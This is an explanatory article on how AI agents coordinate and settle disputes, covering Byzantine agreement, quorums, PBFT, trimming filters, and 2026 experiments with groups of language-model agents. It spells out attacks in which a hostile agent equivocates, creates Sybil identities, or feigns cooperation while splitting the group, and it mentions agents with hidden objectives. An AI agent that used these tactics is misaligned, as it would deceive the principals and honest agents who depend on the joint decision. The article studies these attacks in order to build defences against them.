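# Coordination and dispute resolution among AI agents: how they work, how they are exploited, and how they are made robust

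## What do agents need to agree on, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a program, now often built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents that share a goal, a budget or a loading bay need a mechanism, which is a set of rules that turns the agents' messages and actions into one joint outcome.

Research on such rules is much older than language models. Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, drew together work from economics, computer science and organisation theory, and defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". By this definition, agents whose activities don't depend on each other have nothing to coordinate. They also noted that a programmer usually controls the incentives of every part of a program, whereas people have motives of their own.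 That was a fair description of software in 1994, but it fails when the parts are agents belonging to different firms, each instructed to look after its owner's interests.

### Seven agents and a delivery

In an invented example, seven small food producers, including a bakery, a dairy and a brewery, supply the same supermarket depot, and each has its own agent. The depot offers the group one unloading slot a week, on Tuesday or Thursday morning, and opens its gate only if all seven name the same day. The firms share three hired trucks, which is fewer than they would like. The bakery's and dairy's agents are also still disputing a delivery from last week. The truck run by the dairy's agent arrived four hours late, and the bakery's bread went stale. The bakery's agent wants compensation, but the dairy's agent says the bakery loaded late.

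These agents have four needs. They need a shared decision between Tuesday and Thursday. They need a division of tasks and resources, which settles who does the loading and who gets which truck. They need an order of action, since a truck cannot leave until it is loaded and two trucks cannot use one bay at once. They also need a way to settle disagreements, including the one about the bread.

Malone and Crowston matched several coordination needs with known remedies. In their example, three workers in a workshop who all want the same machine could use it first come, first served, have fixed hours each, let a manager decide, or bid for it. For steps that depend on earlier steps, their table lists notification, sequencing and tracking. It lists scheduling and synchronisation for activities that must or must not happen at the same time, but has no row for disputes.

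The four needs are worth separating because a mechanism that serves one can be useless for another. Voting is a sensible way for seven agents to choose between Tuesday and Thursday, but a poor way to find out who loaded the truck late, because five of them were not there.

Some joint work needs no agreement. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (2026), a blog post by a distributed-systems researcher, takes a theorem that Hellerstein and Alvaro set out in 2020 and applies it to AI agents. Programs that only add information can run without coordinating and still end up consistent, but programs that retract or change information cannot. If the seven agents only append arrival times to a shared log, none of them has to wait for the others. If one agent can delete another's entry, they need rules about who may do so and when. The theorem covers only consistency, so the agents could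 still end up with a consistent log full of false arrival times.

### Wanting to match, and wanting to win

Suppose only the bakery and the brewery have to pick a day, and neither cares which. Game theorists call this a pure coordination problem. In each cell of the table, the first number is the bakery's payoff and the second is the brewery's.

| | Brewery picks Tuesday | Brewery picks Thursday |
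|---|---|---|
| **Bakery picks Tuesday** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bakery picks Thursday** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are two good outcomes, and neither agent gains by moving away from either. The only danger is that the agents pick different days.

Agents with identical goals can still fail to coordinate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These were GPT-3.5 models, which are now several generations old, and no convention was declared before they met.

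Agents can mostly solve this problem by communicating. One agent announces "Tuesday" and the others follow. Because they all want the same thing, none of them has a reason to lie or to choose a different day. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination, and they therefore expect it to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

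Suppose the bakery and the dairy each have a truck for the day, with a few hours to spare. Each firm starts with a payoff of 1. Lending the spare hours lowers the lender's payoff by 1 and raises the borrower's by 2.

| | Dairy lends | Dairy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery lends** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bakery keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The bakery does better by keeping its hours, whatever the dairy does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the dairy lends, and 1 instead of 0 if the dairy keeps. The dairy faces the same payoffs, so both keep their hours and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by lending. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on it with the same payoffs. In single-shot games of this type, with no further mechanism in place, all six refused to cooperate throughout. Announcements don't help here, because an agent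 would say "I will lend" whether or not it meant it.

Hammond and colleagues call it conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. One of their milder examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They warn that conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, though they expect miscoordination to become less of a problem. If they are right, agents will still need mechanisms for coordination and dispute resolution as models improve.

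Many cases fall in between. The bakery prefers Tuesday and the brewery prefers Thursday, but either would rather accept the other's day than miss the slot. Each still has a reason to exaggerate how bad the other's day would be.

### The main mechanisms

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of language-model agents in groups, lists debate, voting, judges, consensus and orchestrators as the common ways to reach a joint decision. Economics and law supply several more.

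- A fixed convention settles the question in advance, for instance "Tuesday, unless the depot is shut".
- A central orchestrator is a single agent, or an ordinary program, that gives the others their orders.
- In bidding, agents name a price for a truck or a job, and a rule determines who wins and what the winner pays.
- In voting, each agent states a choice and a rule counts the choices, sometimes after a debate in which the agents read one another's arguments and revise their own.
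- In a consensus protocol, agents exchange messages in rounds until a quorum, the number of matching votes that the rules require, has backed the same value.
- A contract fixes payments between agents that depend on what each of them then does, while a mediator is a third party that chooses on behalf of those agents that hand it the choice, following a plan they can all read beforehand.
- Arbitration leaves a quarrel to an outsider who looks at the evidence from both sides and gives a ruling.

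Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, also sort groups of agents by structure, as centralised, distributed or peer-to-peer, and credit decentralised control with keeping a system running when some of its components fail. The structure also affects where a group is vulnerable. Anyone who takes over an orchestrator controls all three trucks. A peer-to-peer group has no single agent that controls the rest, but its members have to check one another, which takes messages and time.

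### Safety and liveness

A mechanism can produce a wrong or contradictory decision, so that the bakery's goods arrive on Tuesday and the brewery's on Thursday, or it can produce no decision. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) named the two requirements that rule out these failures. Safety means that the system never reaches a bad decision, and liveness means that it eventually reaches a decision.

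*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties, treating a run of a system as an endless sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. "No two agents ever commit to different slots" is therefore a safety property, and "every agent eventually commits to a slot" is a liveness property. The paper also proves that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

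Neither is much use alone. As the programming newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, because it never does anything bad.

These definitions matter when assigning blame. A breach of safety can leave evidence, such as two signed messages from one agent that name different days, but a missing decision leaves no comparable evidence because it might still arrive. With a deadline, the failure can be checked. "All seven commit by six o'clock on Monday" is a safety property under the 1985 definition, because at six anyone with a full record can see whether it held. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock (a state in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed) as a safety property, although the people at the depot would notice a deadlock as a failure to decide.

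An attacker can target either requirement. Suppose a slot becomes final once four of the seven agents have signed for it, and three honest agents favour Tuesday while three favour Thursday. The seventh agent sends the Tuesday camp a signature for Tuesday and the Thursday camp one for Thursday. Each camp counts four signatures and loads its trucks. Computer scientists call it equivocation when an agent tells different agents different things in the same round. Raising the quorum to all seven prevents this attack, but it also lets the same agent halt the delivery by signing nothing.

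Any choice of quorum has to balance those two dangers, and there are proven limits on how many liars a group of a given size can withstand. Groups of language models seem to fail more often by stalling (losing liveness), which accounted for most of the breakdowns in the experiments of *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026).

### Who causes the trouble

An honest agent follows the agreed protocol. Agents deviate from it for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason. For example, a fine that deters a greedy agent will not stop one that is malfunctioning.

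A faulty agent tries to follow the protocol but makes mistakes, such as hallucinating an arrival time. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes such agents from adversarial ones, which ignore the protocol and may send conflicting messages to different neighbours. It calls both Byzantine, the traditional term for an agent that may deviate in any way, through fault or malice. The grouping makes sense because the other agents cannot tell an error from a lie, so a defence has to work on the messages themselves, regardless of why they are wrong.

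One Byzantine agent can stop a group from cooperating. In an earlier experiment, four language-model agents played a Stag Hunt, a game in which the large prize requires everyone to join in. Letting them broadcast a single word before they played raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) added an agent that always signals cooperation and always defects, and group cooperation disappeared. A substantial share of the other agents kept cooperating even after they detected the betrayal, which made them easier to exploit.

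A selfish agent deviates only when it gains by doing so. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) explained why selfish agents need separate treatment from Byzantine ones. Defences against Byzantine agents assume a limit on how many there are. No such limit is plausible for selfish agents when the machines belong to different owners, because every one of them may be selfish. Theories that allow only for selfish agents can fail if a single broken machine acts against its own interest. The BAR model therefore allows for Byzantine, altruistic and rational (selfish) participants together.

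The same paper explains why some misbehaviour is hard to prove. If the dairy's agent signs a promise and then signs a message that contradicts it, the two signatures prove that the agent misbehaved. If the agent never replies, the bakery's agent can complain, but an outsider has only one party's word against the other's. A selfish agent may also send a message that the rules permit, such as "timed out", instead of doing the work it owed. This delays everyone, and nobody can easily prove that the message was improper.

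Colluding agents work together against the rest of the group. Aiyer and colleagues assumed that selfish agents do not collude, counted any that do as Byzantine, and left the harder case to later work. That is a large assumption for seven firms in one trade. Agents that share a task can also collude. *Colosseum* (2026) examines groups that are nominally cooperative but include agents with hidden objectives, such as ones encoded in a model's weights.

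An agent can also pose as many. If the brewery quietly registers five extra agents, the group grows from seven to twelve and the brewery holds half the votes. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Defences therefore tend to make identities scarce or hard to obtain. Yang and colleagues infer that claiming a system is safe so long as only a certain fraction of its agents are malicious means little until someone has defined who counts as an agent. Where agents can create other agents, the number of agents may change while the system runs.

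The attacker can also be outside the group. Yang and colleagues consider outsiders who control content that the agents read, users who come in through the ordinary interface, and whoever controls shared parts such as the coordinator or the message router. A forged traffic bulletin could send seven honest agents to the depot on the wrong day, and so could an accidental error in the bulletin. Having more agents may not help much, because if five of them run on the same model and read the same bulletin, their five votes for Thursday may carry little more information than one.

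## How can agents reach one decision when some of them lie?

At the depot, one lying agent could commit the group to both days when the quorum was four, and could block the delivery when it was seven. A quorum of five prevents both failures, even if two of the seven agents are Byzantine ("liars" for short). The reasoning behind that number comes from work on redundant computers, in which several processors do the same job so that the machine keeps working if one fails.

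*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studies how agents, in this case processors, can share private values such as clock readings when an unknown few of them are faulty and may lie. The paper requires all honest agents to end up with the same list, which has one entry for each agent and shows the actual value held by each honest one. A liar's entry can be any value, provided the lists still match, and nobody has to work out who lied. Each honest agent then applies the same rule to its list, such as a majority vote, and they all get the same answer.

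### Three agents cannot cope with one liar

In an example with only the bakery, the dairy and the brewery, the bakery's agent picks a day and tells the other two agents, which then compare what they were told. The example assumes that every message arrives, that receivers know who sent it, and that they notice if one is missing. Lamport later recalled that before Pease and colleagues published their result, people generally assumed that a group of three processors could tolerate one faulty member.

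*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains the mistake with a story about generals who must all attack or all retreat. The same argument applies to delivery days. The table shows what the dairy's agent hears in two situations.

| Who is lying | Bakery tells the dairy | Brewery tells the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Brewery | "Tuesday" | "The bakery told me Thursday" |
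| Bakery | "Tuesday" | "The bakery told me Thursday" |

If the brewery's agent is the liar, the bakery's agent really did choose Tuesday, and the dairy's agent has to go with Tuesday. If the bakery's agent is the liar, it told the dairy's agent Tuesday and the brewery's agent Thursday, and the brewery's agent is truthfully reporting what it heard. The dairy's agent hears the same messages in both cases, so it has to choose Tuesday in both. By the same reasoning, the brewery's agent has to choose Thursday, the day it heard directly from the bakery's agent. When the bakery's agent is the liar, the two honest agents therefore load their trucks for different days.

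More discussion doesn't help. Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three agents, even with unlimited rounds, because the liar can keep its story consistent indefinitely. The formal proof matters, since Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like the one above because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

### Four agents can

With a fourth agent, from a cannery, two rounds of messages are enough. In the first round, the bakery's agent tells the other three which day it has chosen. In the second, each of those three tells the other two what it heard. Each now has three reports of the bakery's choice and takes the majority, or an agreed default if there is no majority.

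Suppose the bakery's agent lies, sending "Tuesday" to the dairy and the brewery and "Thursday" to the cannery. After the second round, all three hold two reports of Tuesday and one of Thursday, so all three record Tuesday. Now suppose the bakery's agent is honest and the cannery's agent lies about what it heard. The dairy's agent has "Tuesday" from the bakery and the brewery and "Thursday" from the cannery, so it records Tuesday. The agents repeat this for each member's choice, and all finish with the same list of votes.

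In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to withstand *f* liars, so two liars require seven agents. Lamport and colleagues show why six are too few, using the fact that three agents can't withstand one liar. Suppose a procedure let six agents withstand two liars. Three agents could then run it by each playing two of the six parts. A single liar among the three would control only two parts, which the procedure is supposed to handle, so the three agents would withstand one liar, contradicting the known result.

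The same paper shows that the bound still holds if the generals need only rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

The procedure also requires a lot of communication. It takes *f* + 1 rounds, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no solution can use fewer. With seven agents and two liars, the last of the three rounds can take 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages, and that only shares one agent's choice.

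This gives the agents a shared list, which may still contain lies. If the five honest agents split three to two for Tuesday, two liars voting for Thursday will change the result to Thursday. Lamport and colleagues argue that when honest opinion is that evenly divided, neither outcome can be called bad. This seems fair for choosing between two delivery days, but much less fair for deciding whether the dairy owes the bakery money.

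### What signatures change

The dairy's agent was stuck because it couldn't check what the brewery's agent claimed to have heard. Digital signatures make that check possible, which lets three agents cope with one liar. If the bakery's agent has to sign its choice, the brewery's agent can't invent a "Thursday" that the bakery's agent never sent. If the bakery's agent signs Tuesday for one recipient and Thursday for the other, the two recipients swap their signed messages and see the contradiction. Both then hold the same two messages and apply whatever rule they agreed on for such cases.

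A liar could also hold back the second signed message and show it to one honest agent at the last moment, leaving no time to pass it on. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by having each agent add its own signature when it relays a message. By the last round, a message that is new to an honest agent must carry *f* + 1 signatures. Only *f* agents are liars, so at least one honest agent signed the message earlier and has already sent it to everyone.

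With this procedure, honest agents end up with the same list however many liars there are. Their decision can still be bad, because a majority of liars would win any vote based on the list. For honest agents to outvote *f* liars, the group needs at least 2*f* + 1 members, the figure Lamport gives for systems with signatures.

Old signatures stay valid, so a liar that kept last week's signed "Tuesday" could reuse it this week. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend numbering the messages so that no agent signs the same one twice.

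### Why a quorum of five works

So far, every message has had a deadline, and an agent that missed it was known to be at fault. On the internet there may be no such deadline, and an agent that hasn't answered may be hostile, broken or just slow. The group has to be able to decide without hearing from everyone, so it waits only for a quorum of agents to answer.

With seven agents and up to two liars, the choice of quorum works out as follows.

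| Votes needed | Members that any two quorums must share | Honest members among those shared | Can the five honest agents decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 1 | possibly none | yes |
| 5 | at least 3 | at least 1 | yes |
| 6 | at least 5 | at least 3 | no |

Any two groups of five share at least three members, because they have ten places between them and there are only seven agents. At most two of those three are liars, so one quorum could back Tuesday and another Thursday only if at least one honest agent backed both, which honest agents don't do. With a quorum of four, the only shared member might be a liar, which is how the attack on the depot worked. A quorum of six would let two liars block every decision by staying silent.

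The same arithmetic explains why the group needs seven members. Out of *n* agents, *f* may never answer, so the quorum can't be larger than *n* − *f*. Two quorums of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members, of which *f* may be liars. That leaves as few as *n* − 3*f* honest agents in the overlap, and this number has to be at least one. Castro and Liskov (2002) use this argument in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* to show that 3*f* + 1 is the minimum when messages can take arbitrarily long. Signatures don't lower this minimum, because they expose an agent that contradicts itself but can't show whether a silent agent is hostile or slow.

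This works only if *f* is a realistic limit on how many agents can fail. Castro and Liskov say replication helps little if the copies tend to fail together, so they recommend using different software, administrators and locations. Seven agents running on one language model would fit the theory poorly, since whatever breaks one will probably break the rest.

### When nobody knows how long a message takes

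Quorums keep the group from making two contradictory decisions, but they don't guarantee that it makes one. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if messages may be delayed without limit, any deterministic procedure that never produces contradictory decisions can run for ever without producing any. This holds even if no agent lies, every message eventually arrives, and at most one agent stops working. The proof assumes that the agents have no clocks and can't tell a stopped agent from a slow one.

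The first of the proof's two steps shows that the agents' starting preferences can't always settle the outcome. Suppose they always did. We could then line up starting positions, from one that leads to Tuesday to one that leads to Thursday, so that each differs from the next in one agent's preference. Two neighbouring positions in the line must lead to different days, and they differ only in one agent's preference, say the dairy's. If the dairy's agent stops before it sends anything, the other agents must still decide, because the procedure is supposed to work even if one agent stops. But they can't tell which of the two positions they are in, so they choose the same day in both. This contradicts the assumption, so some starting position must leave both days open.

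The second step shows that the outcome can stay open. Fischer and colleagues prove that whenever both days are still possible and a message is waiting for delivery, some order of events delivers that message and leaves both days possible. Repeating this for every agent in turn produces an endless run in which every message gets through and nobody ever decides. No agent stops in this run, but the possibility that one could is enough to prevent a decision.

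This result is about liveness, and according to the paper, it doesn't make agreement unachievable in practice. The group stays undecided only if messages are delivered in a very unlucky (or hostile) order. The paper suggests either making more realistic assumptions about timing or accepting a procedure that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer took the first route in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), which describes networks whose message delays are only partly predictable. In one version, message delays have a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the agents know the limit, but it only starts to hold at some unknown time, as when a network outage ends. A procedure for the second kind of network has to work no matter when that time comes. The paper's award citation, DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize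 in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits it with helping people understand that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress when the network is stable. Most practical designs now work this way.

### Replacing a leader that stalls

The best-known design of this kind is PBFT, named after the paper that introduced it, Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). One agent, the leader, proposes decisions, and the others check them. With seven agents, a decision goes through three steps.

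1. The leader gives the decision a number and sends its proposal to the other six, for instance "decision 14 is Tuesday".
2. Each agent that accepts the proposal tells all the others. An honest agent accepts only one proposal per number from the same leader. An agent moves on when it knows that five agents, counting the leader, back the same proposal.
3. Each agent that has got this far announces it. When an agent has five such announcements, including its own, the decision is final.

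The depot isn't part of the group, so it waits until three agents report the same result. At most two agents in the group are liars, so at least one of the three is honest.

The third step protects the decision if the group changes leaders. After the second step, perhaps only one agent knows that Tuesday had five backers. If the leader disappeared then, the next one might propose Thursday in good faith. After the third step, five agents have announced that they hold proof that Tuesday had five backers. A new leader must collect reports from five agents before starting, and at least one honest agent belongs to both groups of five. That agent's report obliges the new leader to propose Tuesday again. The other agents repeat the new leader's work and reject its proposal if it has left something out.

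Suppose the leader is hostile and has one accomplice. The leader sends "Tuesday" to three honest agents and "Thursday" to the other two. With the two liars' votes, Tuesday can reach the five needed to commit, but Thursday can reach only four. The leader may leave two honest agents waiting, but it can't get them to commit to Thursday.

A hostile leader can also propose nothing. Each agent therefore starts a timer when it receives a request and calls for a new leader if the timer runs out. Leadership rotates in a fixed order, so two liars can hold it for at most two turns in a row. They can't force out an honest leader by themselves, because a change requires calls from at least three agents.

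If the timer is set to ten minutes, a hostile leader wastes the first ten and its accomplice, next in line, wastes another ten. The third leader is honest and gets twenty minutes, because the agents double the waiting time after each failed change in case a slow network is making them replace good leaders. The liars have delayed the group by about twenty minutes but haven't caused a wrong decision. If someone is also attacking the network, the delays can be longer, and the group may decide nothing until the attack ends.

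A subtler leader could make each proposal just before the timer runs out. These rules would not remove it, and every delivery decision would take almost ten minutes longer than it should. A shorter timer would reduce the delay, but honest leaders would be replaced more often on slow days.

In ordinary use, the protocol adds little overhead. Castro and Liskov built a file system on it that ran only 3% slower than a standard one with no protection. That first version didn't include the code for changing leaders, so the figure doesn't measure performance under a hostile leader. In their 2002 tests, with four and seven copies, the results ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower than ordinary file systems. The later version also restores each machine to a clean state at regular intervals, even if nobody suspects it has been compromised. An attacker therefore has to take over a third of the machines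 within a few minutes, whereas before it could have done so over several years.

These were fast machines handling files, but when the participants are language models, a failed round can mean waiting for every model to produce another answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, object to leaders for this reason and because a quorum may accept a leader's mediocre answer when another agent has a better one. In their alternative, several agents write answers at the same time and a second group scores them all, so there is no leader to attack. However, their design assumes a known limit on message delays. Castro and Liskov avoided relying on such a limit for safety, reasoning that delaying an honest agent is usually easier than taking it over.

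PBFT also requires honest agents to produce identical results from identical inputs, which language models often don't do. When agents estimate something, such as how long unloading will take, honest agents may give different answers. Castro and Liskov suggest that the leader collect signed estimates from five of the seven agents and that everyone use the median. At least three of the five are honest, so the median must fall within the range of the honest estimates.

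### Agreeing on a number

Agents can also agree on a number without a leader by repeatedly exchanging estimates and moving their own closer to the others'. A single extreme report can shift a simple average by any amount, so the usual defence is a trimming filter. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, describe the standard version, in which each agent sorts the reports, discards the *f* lowest and *f* highest, and uses only the rest.

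Suppose the seven agents estimate the wait at the depot, in minutes, and report 0, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 50. The plain average is 15.4, which is higher than six of the seven reports. With two possible liars, the filter removes the two lowest reports, 0 and 10, and the two highest, 13 and 50. The remaining reports, 11, 12 and 12, average 11.7. If 0 and 50 were the lies, the honest average was 11.6, so the filter came close to it, although it also discarded two honest reports.

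Discarding the two highest and two lowest numbers works even when no one knows which reports are false. If a remaining number were higher than every honest report, the two numbers discarded from the top would be at least as high, so all three would have to come from liars, and there are only two. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so every remaining number must be between the lowest and highest honest reports.

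Liars can still equivocate by sending different agents different values. Suppose the honest reports are 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13 minutes, and both liars report 13 to the dairy's agent and 10 to the brewery's. After discarding the two lowest and two highest reports, the dairy's agent averages 12, 12 and 13 to get 12.3, and the brewery's agent averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. These results differ by 1.3 minutes, while the honest estimates originally differed by up to 3. With at least 3*f* + 1 agents, further rounds can bring the honest agents' estimates as close together as needed.

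Whatever the value of *f*, the filter can discard a correct report because it is far from the others. If only the truck that reported 50 was actually in the queue, the group has discarded its one estimate based on observation.

### When agents hear only from their neighbours

In a large group, each agent may only be in touch with a few others, and trimming can then prevent agreement even when nobody lies. For example, eight agents might be split evenly between two towns, with each hearing from the three others in its own town and one agent in the other. They allow for one liar, so each discards the lowest and the highest report it receives. Agents in the first town start with an estimate of 10 minutes, and those in the second start with 20. An agent in the first town hears 10, 10, 10 and 20, discards one of the 10s and the 20, and stays at 10. An agent in the second town discards the 10 and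 one of the 20s and stays at 20, so the two towns never agree.

A condition that Anand and Pappas restate from earlier work rules out this kind of stand-off. It must hold for every way of setting aside up to *f* agents as possible liars and dividing the rest into a left camp, a right camp and, optionally, some agents in between. In each case, at least one agent in either the left or the right camp must hear from at least *f* + 1 honest agents outside its own camp. An agent with that many outside sources can't always discard them all, so some outside information gets through. In the two towns, every agent has only one outside source, but the condition requires at least one agent to have two.

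Checking the condition takes a lot of work. Anand and Pappas checked it for their test network by going through every possible division of the agents. Each agent can go into any of four groups, so there are up to 16,384 cases for seven agents and about a trillion for twenty.

The two towns could still agree by another method. Any network can in principle reach agreement if it has at least 3*f* + 1 agents and if cutting it in two would require removing more than 2*f* of them. The towns meet both requirements. There are then enough separate routes between any two agents to send a message along several of them and have the unaltered copies outnumber the altered ones. This requires a lot of relaying. If agents sign their messages, the honest agents only need to be able to reach one another through other honest agents, since nobody can alter a signed message unnoticed.

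### Lies that look reasonable

A trimming filter removes extreme values, so a sensible liar will avoid them. In the earlier example, the honest estimates were 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13. If both liars tell everyone 13, the filtered average is 12.3, and if both say 10, it is 11. The agents still reach agreement, but the liars have shifted the result slightly without reporting anything that looks odd.

Shifting the average by a minute hardly matters, but liars can shift it more when the honest agents' estimates are further apart. Suppose the honest estimates are 10, 11, 12, 40 and 45 minutes, perhaps because some of the agents have heard about roadworks. If both liars say 10, the remaining reports are 10, 11 and 12, and the average is 11. If both say 45, the remaining reports are 12, 40 and 45, and the average is 32.3. Two liars can therefore choose between a wait of 11 minutes and one of more than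 half an hour, using only numbers that an honest agent also reported.

Anand and Pappas acknowledge this weakness in their tests on language models, where the hostile agents pushed towards the extremes that the filter is built to remove. Stricter trimming would not solve it, because the false reports are identical to honest ones. The agents would first have to narrow their honest disagreement, for example by checking whether there are roadworks.

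## Do groups of language models reach agreement when a member is hostile?

The protocols that withstand liars rely on honest members following every rule exactly. But developers often just describe the goal to a group of language models in a prompt and leave them to reach a decision through discussion. Two experiments from 2026 tested this approach on a very simple decision, picking a whole number.

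### A number that nobody cares about

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer give each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short justification that all others can read, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counts as valid agreement only if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. Agents aren't rewarded for any specific number, so honest agents have no reason to hold out for a particular one.

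The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They played in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Even with no hostile agents, fewer than half the runs succeeded.

| Runs without hostile agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that some agents may be malicious | 59.1% |
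| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |

The paper reports 600 of these runs, but 25 runs for each of its 12 combinations of model, group size and prompt would total 300.

The warning was false, since every agent was honest, but it still lowered the success rate and roughly doubled the time that successful groups needed. The paper describes the other prompt as leaving out any mention of malicious agents, but the printed version includes an assurance that everyone is honest. The 16-point difference is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and a prompt with neither might give a result somewhere in between.

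A few lines of code would win this game every time by having each agent announce its starting number in the first round and adopt the lowest one in the second. The models had the same information, plus a prompt advising them to look at what most agents were proposing. That advice helps little at the start, when the numbers are random and there is usually no majority.

### Adding hostile agents

The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of hostile agents. They told the hostile agents to seem cooperative while proposing numbers that would cause confusion or division. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely stopped on an invalid result, so the attack damaged liveness much more than safety.

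The hostile agents couldn't have caused these timeouts with their votes alone. Even when four of the twelve agents were hostile, the eight honest agents made up exactly the two-thirds needed to end the game. Either the honest agents never settled on one number, or they didn't all recognise that they had.

The prompt may be part of the cause. Honest agents were told in one line that *all* agents had to propose the same number to win, and in another that only the honest ones did. An agent that follows the first line will keep playing as long as one hostile agent proposes a different number. It can't apply the second because it doesn't know which agents are honest. PBFT avoids this problem because it requires only a fixed quorum of matching votes, regardless of who cast them.

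These attackers were also weaker than the liars in the classical theory. They had to send every agent the same message, and they couldn't impersonate anyone or block messages. The study used a single set of hostile instructions and two models from one family, so it can't show how much harm a better attacker would do.

### Putting a filter in front of the model

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller open model from Meta. Each agent saw only the previous round's proposals, and the honest agents succeeded if they all held the same number at the end. Some hostile agents pushed towards 50 and others towards 0, to split the honest agents.

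Under the 3*f* + 1 bound, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven hostile ones if every agent can communicate with every other. The models often failed to reach agreement when there were far fewer hostile agents. This is consistent with the theory, which shows that a suitable procedure exists but not that a group of agents will find it through discussion.

Anand and Pappas then added a trimming filter, which removed the highest and lowest proposals before they reached the model. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. The table gives results from two of their smaller tests, each with ten trials per setting.

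| | No hostile agents | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no filter | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| First test, filter set to the true number of hostile agents | not needed | 100% | 100% |
| Second test, no filter | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Second test, filter set for six hostile agents | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second test matters in practice because a defender rarely knows how many agents are hostile. Assuming six hostile agents when there were fewer did no harm, and it even helped when there were none. With 15 agents, discarding six proposals from each end leaves only two or three in the middle, so the agents all saw nearly the same numbers and had little to disagree about. Discarding so many honest proposals does no harm when any number will do, but it could make the result less accurate when the agents are estimating something real.

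Giving the unfiltered agents more time didn't help. With six hostile agents, they failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Lowering the randomness of the models' answers helped somewhat, but they still failed half the time with four hostile agents.

The filter kept working with more than seven hostile agents, which is more than the theory guarantees it can handle. The attackers' behaviour explains this more than the filter's strength does, since they pushed towards the extremes and had not been told about the filter.

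The samples are also small, so the success rates are uncertain. A group that succeeded in ten out of ten trials could have a true success rate as low as about 70%. Across different tests at the same randomness setting, unfiltered groups with two hostile agents succeeded between 10% and 70% of the time.

Anand and Pappas also tried a network in which each agent heard from only some of the others. Unfiltered agents did well with up to four hostile members, and the filter added little. The paper attributes this to the network's dense connections, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the filter helped most when every agent was connected to every other.

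If all the agents receive the same trimmed list, the last step doesn't need a language model. A program that takes the middle number would give every agent the same answer at once. Both experiments suggest letting models make the proposals and leaving the agreement to code.

### Would stronger models do better?

No published study appears to have rerun either number game with a frontier model. This is a large gap, because the models tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. With no hostile agents, Qwen3-14B succeeded about four times as often as Qwen3-8B, so the failure rates may be a poor guide to current systems.

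*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) comes closer. It tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a game where agents had competing reasons to prefer different outcomes. The open models reached consensus less often than human players, and only when agents messaged the whole group or one answer had a majority at the start. Groups that agreed usually did so by round 30. In the rest, different neighbourhoods of agents stayed stuck on different answers.

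In a network of tight clusters with few links between them, GPT-5.6 Sol never reached consensus unless the agents could send messages. This resembles the stand-off between the two towns, where each agent mostly saw neighbours who already agreed with it. No agent in this game was trying to sabotage the group, so the result doesn't show how the model would cope with a hostile member.

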